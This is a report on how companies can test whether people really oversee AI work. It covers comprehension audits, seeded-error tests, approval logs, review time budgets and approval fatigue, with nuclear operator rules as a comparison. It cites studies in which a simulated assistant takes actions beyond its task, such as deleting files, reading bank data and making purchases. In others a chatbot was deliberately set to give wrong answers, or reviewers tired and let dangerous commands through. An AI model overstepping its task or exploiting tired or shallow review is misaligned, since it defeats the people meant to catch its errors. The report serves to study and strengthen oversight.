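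| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call modest, are enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. But passing all 17 does not show that a company's staff understand nearly everything. At 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above about 16%, since solving (1 − p)¹⁷ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.16. If one contribution in ten would fail, the company would still pass all 17 about one time in six. To rule out failure rates above 5% at the same confidence, it would need 59 passes in a row.

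These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and the company needs 29 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding one. Seventeen passes would then rule out only true failure rates above about 27%.

Audits of suspicious work should find problems sooner, but companies cannot use the results to estimate the failure rate in other work, so Bodkin and colleagues want them reported separately from random audits. A random sample of 17 contributions describes only the company as a whole. If the company has ten equally productive teams, most of them will have only one or two audits.

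### Cramming, conflicts of interest and cost

A team that hears about an audit might study its own code for the first time. This helps the team understand the code, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. The auditors want to learn about all the contributions they did not choose, which nobody has studied in preparation.

Short notice makes cramming harder, and the auditors also look for written evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. If an answer sounds rehearsed, they can depart from their planned questions, since a team member who has memorised an explanation of a combined score may not be able to say what happens to a run that stops early. If they see someone using AI to produce answers, they can treat those answers as showing no understanding. They also have to avoid underestimating people, because someone who is nervous or working in a second language may understand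 far more than a halting answer suggests. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow time and to repeat answers back to confirm them.

Auditors may have reasons to be lenient. Managers can pressure internal auditors not to delay a release, and external auditors may depend on the company for income or access. There are few leading AI companies, so an auditing firm that offends one could lose a large part of its market. Bodkin and colleagues would exclude auditors who had a meaningful role in the work, rotate the rest and have a review board supervise them. They think the strongest protection is a legal requirement for external audits in which the company does not choose its auditor. Without that requirement, a company could replace a strict auditor.

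Auditors' preparation takes up most of the time. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, with two full-time auditors working for about three months. They estimate that it would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the initial training or the work of giving auditors access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. Experts who can question a leading AI company's researchers are scarce, so auditors' time may limit the number of audits more than staff time does.

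AI examiners could make simpler checks much cheaper. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes one for students, who may write their code with AI but must then answer three questions about it in writing, in a recorded room with no supervisor. An employer could use something similar for frequent checks, provided that people had tested the examiner's questions and marking. It would be less suitable for deciding whether to halt a release, because an AI examiner might overlook the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors prepare with AI, but require them to conduct the meeting and defend the grade from their own understanding.

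Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal in October 2026, before anyone had tried the audits, and they describe their grading rules as immature. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, with a target of at least 90% agreement. Agreement would show that the grades are consistent, but not that they are right. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, the staff might understand their work very well, or the audits might be poor at finding gaps.

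### How nuclear operators requalify

The nuclear power industry, one of those Bainbridge wrote about, has tested its operators for decades. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a reactor operator's licence lasts six years and covers a single facility. Operators must pass further tests to keep it.

| | US reactor operators | Comprehension audits, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Every licensed operator | Teams whose work the auditors select |
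| How often | An operating test every year and a written examination in each programme of up to 24 months | Whenever auditors choose, within a budget |
| Warning | The plant schedules tests in advance | Short notice |
| Whose knowledge counts | Each individual's, and the crew's performance together | The team's combined knowledge |
| After a failure | The regulator may require more training before the operator returns to duty | Dependent releases stop until the team shows that it understands the work |

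The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to base the content of licensing examinations partly on a systematic analysis of operators' duties, which is close to the first step of Lin and colleagues' template. The operating test usually takes place in a simulator, where examiners can introduce malfunctions safely. Under the NRC's manual for inspectors, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), every operator should face at least two simulated scenarios, each with at least five malfunctions. Each operator should also perform at least five shorter tasks, including at least two for which the usual procedure is not enough.

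Operators may consult reference documents in some written examinations, but a question counts as flawed if they can answer it simply by looking it up. An operator who fails cannot pass the second examination by memorising the correct answers to the first, because the conditions must change. In a simulator scenario, the changes must be large enough to require different actions. The payment company could likewise change the conditions by asking about a provider that discards keys after an hour, or one that never discards them.

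The NRC also limits how far good performance can make up for serious mistakes. Under the 2021 revision of its licensing examination standard, an applicant with more than one critical performance deficiency fails the simulator test, according to an NRC presentation. The separate minimum scores in the payment test serve the same purpose.

Inspectors calculate separate failure rates for individuals and crews. If either exceeds 20%, they record a deficiency in the operators' knowledge and abilities. Every operator takes the test, so the plant doesn't have to estimate its failure rate from a sample. Testing individuals as well as crews also addresses a weakness in comprehension audits, where one expert can answer for colleagues who approve work alone.

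The rules also require operators to stay in practice. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete at least 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duties. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for people who have not reviewed a system for several months.

Other parts of the regime would be harder to copy. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the theory behind the systems nuclear operators work with is well understood, unlike the theory behind advanced AI. A plant also changes slowly enough for a simulator to match it, but an AI company may replace much of its code before anyone can write an exam on it. The nuclear rules may also change, since NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a planned proposal that affects the part of the regulations covering operators.

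NRC inspectors rely on examinations and also watch operators in the real control room during periods of higher risk, such as start-ups. Comprehension auditors would follow records and statistics about a team's work, but the procedure does not include watching anyone review a change. A team could explain its last contribution well in the meeting and still approve the next one without reading it.

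## Testing whether overseers catch errors

A company can use a seeded-error test to find out whether people notice faults in the work they approve. Someone who knows the work well puts a known mistake into an AI output, and the overseer reviews it among their ordinary tasks. Oertel and colleagues planted errors in small Java programs to compare how well people understood the programs, and an employer can use the same method to measure oversight.

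The payment company could take a sound change to its payout service, plant a mistake in it by moving the key from the request body to the header, and send it to an engineer for approval. Unlike in an unaided check, the engineer would have the AI tools, deadlines and workload of a normal day. The company must make sure that a seeded change cannot go live even if the engineer approves it. Most of the planted mistakes should be silent defects, since a human reviewer isn't needed to find what automatic checks already report.

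### Why overall accuracy misleads

The share of an overseer's decisions that are right is a poor measure of whether they catch errors when the AI rarely makes mistakes, because somebody who approves everything still scores very well. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, that person makes the right decision 98% of the time without catching a single error.

| Overseer | Errors stopped | Correct outputs rejected | Decisions that are right |
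|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 39% of errors and rejects nothing else | About 8 of 20 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Catches 75% of errors but rejects 5% of correct outputs | 15 of 20 | 49 | 94.6% |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

The share of right decisions is

(1 − e) × (1 − f) + e × c,

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, f is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects, and c is the catch rate, the share of errors that the overseer stops. When e is 0.02, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% adds only 2 percentage points. The second overseer looks nearly perfect, although about 12 of the 20 errors get past them.

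The third overseer has a worse score than someone who approves everything, but is the only one of the first three to reach the 75% catch rate that the company in an earlier example needed. Whether they are worth employing depends on how the cost of re-examining 49 sound changes compares with the cost of 15 serious errors. A company should therefore report the catch rate and the rate of false alarms separately, since the catch rate alone would favour the overseer who rejects everything.

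### How many seeded errors a test needs

If 2% of an AI's outputs contain errors, an overseer has to review about 500 outputs to encounter 10 errors, and the company may never learn about some of them. Seeding errors is quicker, but a short test leaves a lot of doubt. If an engineer catches 8 out of 10 seeded errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval).

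The range of plausible catch rates narrows slowly as the number of seeded errors grows. Catching 16 of 20 is consistent with a true rate between 56% and 94%, and catching 80 of 100 with a rate between 71% and 87%. An engineer who catches 80% of seeded errors would need to face about 300 of them before the company could be confident that the true rate is above 75%. No company is likely to give one person that many, but it could pool results from a whole department to estimate the department's average.

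A test with ten errors can identify only those individuals who are very weak at catching them. An engineer who catches half of all errors on average has about a 5% chance of catching 8 or more out of 10. But one who catches 75% on average has only a 53% chance, so a pass mark of 8 would fail nearly half of such engineers.

Adding many more errors would make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding 10 seeded errors to 1,000 outputs raises the share that are wrong only from 2% to about 3%, but if every third output contained an error, reviewers would soon start looking for seeded ones. Researchers can rarely keep people in a laboratory for hundreds of reviews, so they use a much higher error rate than most workplaces would see. Their results may therefore overstate how alert people are at work.

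### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a seeded-error test with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant used a coding agent to build six small functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version of one function was correct, and its first version of another contained a silent defect. Its first version of the third function contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

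Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. If the 71 cases were independent, this would be consistent with a true rate between about 28% and 52%.

In one task, the program added up members' bills, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a $20 charge and a $20 refund would give a balance of $20 instead of zero. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' actions to see how close each came to running a test like this, and counted what happened in the 43 cases where the defect survived.

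| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks. A manager who saw that a reviewer had run extra tests and questioned the agent would have learned very little about the quality of the review. The last row is less worrying than the others because an overseer who spots a defect but can't fix it can still withhold approval. Counting those cases as catches would raise the rate to 45%.

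Participants' confidence was no better as a guide. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so a company can't use these ratings to compare its staff.

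Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that requiring ten-minute reviews would help. It also doesn't show whether approval times in real workplaces reveal poor oversight.

Programming skill made a large difference. The six beginners resolved about 17% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results are consistent with overseers needing to understand the work more than the tool, though the groups of beginners and advanced programmers were very small. One participant, who had accepted the code after running the test cases, admitted, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation".

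The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund error, but only one of 12 resolved an error in a program that merges overlapping class times. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the program merged a class that ended at ten with one that began at ten. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks. The same reviewers could therefore look fairly good or very poor, depending on which errors a company seeds. The 39% is an average over six defects, and a company has to choose its own to match the errors it most needs to stop.

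Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but apparently only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because only six people experienced the second sequence. If the effect is real, a company should space its seeded errors widely, because an overseer who has just caught one will be unusually alert for the next.

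Participants also saw the results of their first three tasks between rounds, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Another said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. People might check real payments more carefully, but they would also encounter far fewer errors to keep them alert.

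### Following an AI's wrong answer

A programmer can miss a defect by not thinking of the right test, but most adults can check the questions in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) with a little arithmetic. Shaw and Nave adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

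The 1,372 participants took part in three main experiments or a small online repeat of the first. Most could consult an AI chatbot, which they were free to ignore, and they consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, about half the time.

| Experiment | Conditions | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Followed the AI when it was right |
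|---|---|---|---|
| First | No time limit or reward | 80% | 93% |
| Second | No time limit | 75% | 80% |
| Second | 30 seconds per question | 72% | 67% |
| Third | No reward or feedback | 80% | 88% |
| Third | Payment for right answers and immediate feedback | 58% | 92% |

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 46% of questions correctly. People who had it answered 71% correctly when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. An even mix of 71% and 32% is about 51%, so the chatbot helped slightly overall, but confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

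Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Their analysis counts everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, which is probably too many people. Participants who worked alone got 54% of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people. Some participants must have thought about the question, made the usual mistake, and then seen that the chatbot gave the same answer.

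Access to a chatbot that was wrong cut accuracy by 14 percentage points across all questions, but people consulted it on only 53% of them. If access had no effect on the questions where people didn't consult it, it cut accuracy by roughly 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on those where they did. That is a large effect, but smaller than a figure of 80% suggests.

The chatbot was also wrong half the time. Few people would knowingly rely on such a system, but most participants received no feedback and had little chance to discover the error rate. They may reasonably have expected the chatbot to be as good at arithmetic as those they already used. The results therefore show how people treat a source they believe to be reliable. An employer cannot use them to estimate what share of rare errors its staff would accept.

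Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%. People also became slightly more likely to accept right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Even with both, people got only 46% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had to answer without it.

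Time pressure hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers, but it made those who rejected them less likely to find the right one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rejected it and got the question right about 20% of the time. Under time pressure, they did so only 6% of the time. An overseer with no time to think may therefore reject a wrong AI recommendation and still make a bad decision.

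### Whether seeing the agent's steps helps

Many AI agents display a record of their steps so that people can check how the agent reached a result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies at Microsoft Research to test whether these displays help people find errors. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

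In the first study, participants ran tasks with the existing display, which lists every step with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed but still did not reach the correct answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

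The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Some of the difference may be due to the tasks, which varied between displays. But participants' comments suggest a reason for the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent looked up the price of a pass without showing that it read the wrong price.

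In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record, so that people could click on a requirement and see the evidence for it. They compared this display with the original one, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which they did not consider a meaningful difference.

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected with the old one. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, all of these differences are uncertain.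 Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement may have encouraged false confidence, because the display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded that requirement as met.

### Approving actions one at a time

When an agent can spend money or delete files, its overseer has to catch a bad action before it happens. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

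One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action separately. They approved 96 (40%) of the 238 overreaching actions they saw.

| Action beyond the task | Approved by people who decided on every action |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
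| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, but a traveller might welcome a call to the airport or a reminder about insurance. Excluding the airport call, the approval rate drops to 32%. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk.

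Another group gives clearer evidence that people approve things they do not want. Before the day began, these 35 participants set their own rules for when the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. In 56 of these cases, the participant had said earlier that the assistant should never take that action, but they approved it in 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, but probably not all of them did.

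Overall, people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. A third group had an AI model screen the actions first and refer doubtful ones to them. This group approved 46% of the overreaching actions. All three groups reported feeling highly in control. Yan warns designers that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise when it only postpones the decision.

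### When there is no error to catch

Seeded errors can test only decisions that have a wrong answer, but an expert's work also includes choices between defensible options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. A coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured at each of four points in the analysis. The analysts did not know this and chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

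An analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time by chance. If the agent's preference settled a share s of the decisions and chance settled the rest, then s + (1 − s) × 0.5 = 0.86, so s = 0.72. The agent's preference, which was set by a coin flip, therefore effectively decided about 72% of the choices.

This is evidence that the analysts deferred to the agent, not that they missed errors, because both options were defensible. The analysts may have found the agent's arguments persuasive. But Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who ran the trial, report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

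When an examiner asks overseers to explain their approvals, they may repeat the agent's reasons as their own. To find out what overseers think for themselves, the examiner has to ask them before they see the agent's recommendation.

### What a missed error says about the overseer

An engineer who approves a seeded change may not have looked at it properly, may have looked without knowing what the provider requires, or may have decided that checking was not worth the time because the AI is nearly always right. The catch rate does not distinguish between these causes, although they call for different remedies.

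If the last explanation is correct, an overseer could be right to check carefully in a test and less carefully at work. Suppose a careful review takes five minutes longer than a quick one and catches half of the errors that the quick one misses. If 2% of outputs contain such an error, 1,000 careful reviews take about 83 extra hours and catch 10 more errors, which is more than 8 hours for each additional catch. That would be too long to spend on the colours of a website, but it might be worthwhile for a payment service. If a third of outputs contain an error, as in many laboratory tests, each additional catch takes only about half an hour.

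Only some misses suggest that a person is below the threshold. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, this is most likely in the five cases where participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it. The four cases where they recognised the defect but couldn't fix it may point to weak reconstruction, though an overseer doesn't always need to be able to fix code. The six participants who relied on the automatic checks alone might have understood the code well if they had read it. The 23 cases of general checking are the hardest to interpret, since a person may ask an agent to "check" its work to save effort or because they can't think of a more specific question.

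An examiner can separate these explanations by retesting the engineer after a miss. First, the examiner takes away the AI, returns the same change and says that it contains a serious error. An engineer who now finds the misplaced key and explains why it matters had the necessary knowledge. They may need more time per review, fewer reviews or clearer instructions about which changes to review carefully. If the engineer finds nothing, the examiner can point to the relevant page of the provider's documentation. An engineer who still cannot say what would go wrong probably lacks the understanding the role requires.

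Catches need the same follow-up, because an engineer may reject a change for its odd formatting or because a colleague mentioned that a test was under way. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and then gave another wrong answer 7% of the time. If an engineer rejects the seeded change but cannot say what is wrong with it, the company should count the error as stopped but not treat the catch as evidence that the engineer understands the service.

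## Reading approval records and limiting the load

A company can run seeded-error tests and unaided checks only now and then, but its software records every approval. The payment company's log might show that an engineer approved 990 of the last 1,000 changes, spent 70 seconds on each and asked the agent three questions. These figures are easy to collect, so managers may mistake them for proof of oversight.

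### What each record can and cannot show

| Record | What a manager can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Whether an overseer's habits have changed, or differ from those of colleagues with similar work | Whether the approved work was sound |
| Time per approval | Whether some reviews were too short for anyone to have read the work | Whether a person with the page open was reading it |
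| Overrides | Whether the overseer ever disagrees with the system | Whether the overseer was right to disagree |
| Questions asked | Whether the overseer looks for more evidence when the stakes are high | Whether the overseer understood the answers |
| Escalations | Whether the overseer stops some cases and passes them on | How many other cases needed escalating |

Trends are more useful than single figures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, review times that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex, and overseers who disagree with the agent less and less. Any of these could mean that the overseer is paying less attention, but the overseer may also have become faster with practice, or the agent may have improved.

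A 99% approval rate is especially hard to interpret. Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 outputs and reject ten, all of which contain serious errors.

| | Careful overseer of a good system | Passive approver of a poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with serious errors | 13 | 100 |
| Errors rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Errors approved | 3 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |

The approval rate is the same because it depends on both the system's error rate and the overseer's catch rate, and the log contains neither. The company can tell the two cases apart by having a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of approved outputs. In a sample of 100, the reviewer would find nine errors on average if the approver was passive, and usually none if the overseer was careful. This works only if the second reviewer is good at finding silent defects.

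Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but it also says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back in some settings. But people can reasonably disagree about a plan more often than about a command to list files.

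The log also omits actions that users have let the agent take without asking. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission requests at some point or told the agent to stop asking about a type of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. A company that studies only the recorded approvals could therefore miss the people who review least.

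### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Very short review times are more informative. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, citing company documents, reported on how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, which flags claims where the diagnosis does not match the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it. The investigation found that Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *Cigna sued over new AI-powered claims system* in Becker's ASC Review.

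At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported on a lawsuit by patients, which alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. At the same speed, that would take 20 hours.

If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read most of the patients' files. The denials could still have been correct, because a doctor could study a rule carefully once and then apply it to thousands of matching claims in a few clicks. But California law requires insurers to review cases individually, and according to Axios, the dispute is over whether an algorithm can provide that review or only a person can.

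Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory". It said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge accepted only some of the company's arguments, and the remaining claims went ahead. The case was still open in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

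### Fewer comments on more code

Review records from many organisations can show a shift that no single team would notice. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a code change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

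For ordinary changes with no detected AI use, the review rate stayed near 80%. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of active contributors instead of changes. A manager who looked only at review rates would see little cause for concern.

The comment rate changed much more. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, they left about 1.4 per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes (36% of the early 2024 rate) and 1.8 on other changes (46%).

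Reviewers may not be writing fewer comments overall. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. If the comment rate fell to 36–46% of its old level, each contributor would still receive 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups of changes, but it suggests that the comment rate fell because there was more code than reviewers could attend to, not because they became lazier.

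People reviewed a much smaller share of the changes from 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of them. The share was about half in early 2024 and less than 30% by spring 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%. Over the same period, these accounts, the least reviewed category, grew from about 5% to 15% of all accepted changes. Bodkin and colleagues defined the accounts by volume alone and do not claim that AI wrote their code.

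They describe the fall in comments as "suggestive of reduced attention", and warn that the figures do not prove poor comprehension when they worsen or good comprehension when they are stable. They know of no level of commenting below which understanding has been lost, and want auditors to use the figures only to decide where to look more closely.

There are other reasons for caution. The line counts include files that software generates automatically, which reviewers sensibly skip, so a project could lower its comment rate by adding more of them. Reviewers may also have moved their discussions to meetings or chat. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left a trace, so some of the "other" changes were probably AI-assisted.

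### What reviewers do behind the approvals

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give some idea of how such figures arise. In mid-2025, the developers described reviewing shortcuts of four kinds, each of which can leave a record that looks like a normal review.

| Shortcut | What the record might contain | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did | A plan that the developer discussed and approved | The agent departs from the plan |
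| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | A clean test report | The tests omit something important, such as the payment provider's rule about the key |
| Skimming the code, the agent's explanation or a summary of changes | Several opened files and a short review | A serious mistake looks ordinary |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | An approval like any other | The developer does not know what a mistake would look like |

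One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents gave similar answers. This might look like unusually thorough checking in the approval records, but it would not catch a mistake both agents made.

Approval records can also make oversight look worse than it is. Some developers spent a lot of time on standing instructions for the agent, or worked through its plan and broke the task into pieces small enough to test. After this work, a developer may reasonably approve the result in a minute. Scrutiny also varied with the stakes. One participant was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, while others were stricter with code that had to fit into an existing product.

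These are developers' own accounts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues did not watch them review their agents' work. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so skimming may be riskier now that agents often do work that would take a skilled person a day.

Anthropic's early 2026 study of Claude Code usage supports the idea that people can approve less and still oversee. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report as reposted by The Greek Courier.

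Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something needs correcting. That is plausible, since a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But manual approval was the default at the time, so automatic approval may have increased partly because people learned how to change the setting. Interruptions also rose by only four per 100 turns, and people may interrupt because they have changed their minds or forgotten to mention something. The data show that fewer approvals need not mean less involvement, but not whether experienced users caught more errors.

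### A budget for review time

Before studying how overseers spend their time, a company can work out whether they have enough of it. An overseer who has to make 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has

8 × 60 × 60 / 300 = 96 seconds

for each, with no meetings, breaks or time to switch between tasks. An hour and a half of interruptions reduces this to 78 seconds.

The average also doesn't show how the overseer divides the time. Suppose 30 of the 300 requests are difficult and need ten minutes each. They take five hours, which leaves three hours for the other 270, or 40 seconds each. This plan works only if the overseer can tell which 30 are difficult without reading all 300 properly.

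Participants in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues averaged 10.8 minutes on each small function in which they found and fixed a silent defect. At that pace, 300 reviews would take 54 hours. Most requests need much less time, but a company that assigns one person 300 substantial changes a day has made careful review impossible, however able that person is. Its managers can work this out without collecting any data about the overseer.

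### When asking more often makes people less safe

Companies often respond to a worrying incident by requiring more approvals. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that this can increase the number of dangerous actions that get approved. The argument starts from approval fatigue, the decline in attention from approving many requests in a row. Each request about a harmless action uses up some of the attention the overseer will need for a dangerous one.

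Turan tested the idea in a simulation. An AI model gave each of 125 proposed agent actions a risk score, and the system asked a simulated reviewer about every action above a chosen score. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by 2 percentage points with every request, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after ℓ requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

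With a capacity C of 25, for example, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum at the 65th. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the system asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
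| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the system requests approval too rarely, dangerous actions run without review, but if it does so too often, the reviewer tires and approves them. The safest rate lies in between and rises with the reviewer's capacity.

These results come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and no human participants. Turan says the pattern follows from that assumption. The mix of actions was also artificial, since 83 of the 125 should have needed approval or been blocked.

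The argument also depends on how well the system chooses which requests to send to the reviewer. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, 4 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and the reviewer's reliability follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees all 100 requests, their average reliability is about 56%, so they stop about 2.2 of the 4 dangerous actions. If the system sends only 40 requests, average reliability rises to 94%. The reviewer then stops about 2.8 dangerous actions if the 40 include three of the four, but only 1.9 if they include two. A company that reduces the number of requests without a good way of sorting them could end up stopping fewer dangerous actions.

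Anthropic has since published a study in which it paid 1,053 people to work with a coding agent in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Overall, they blocked 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

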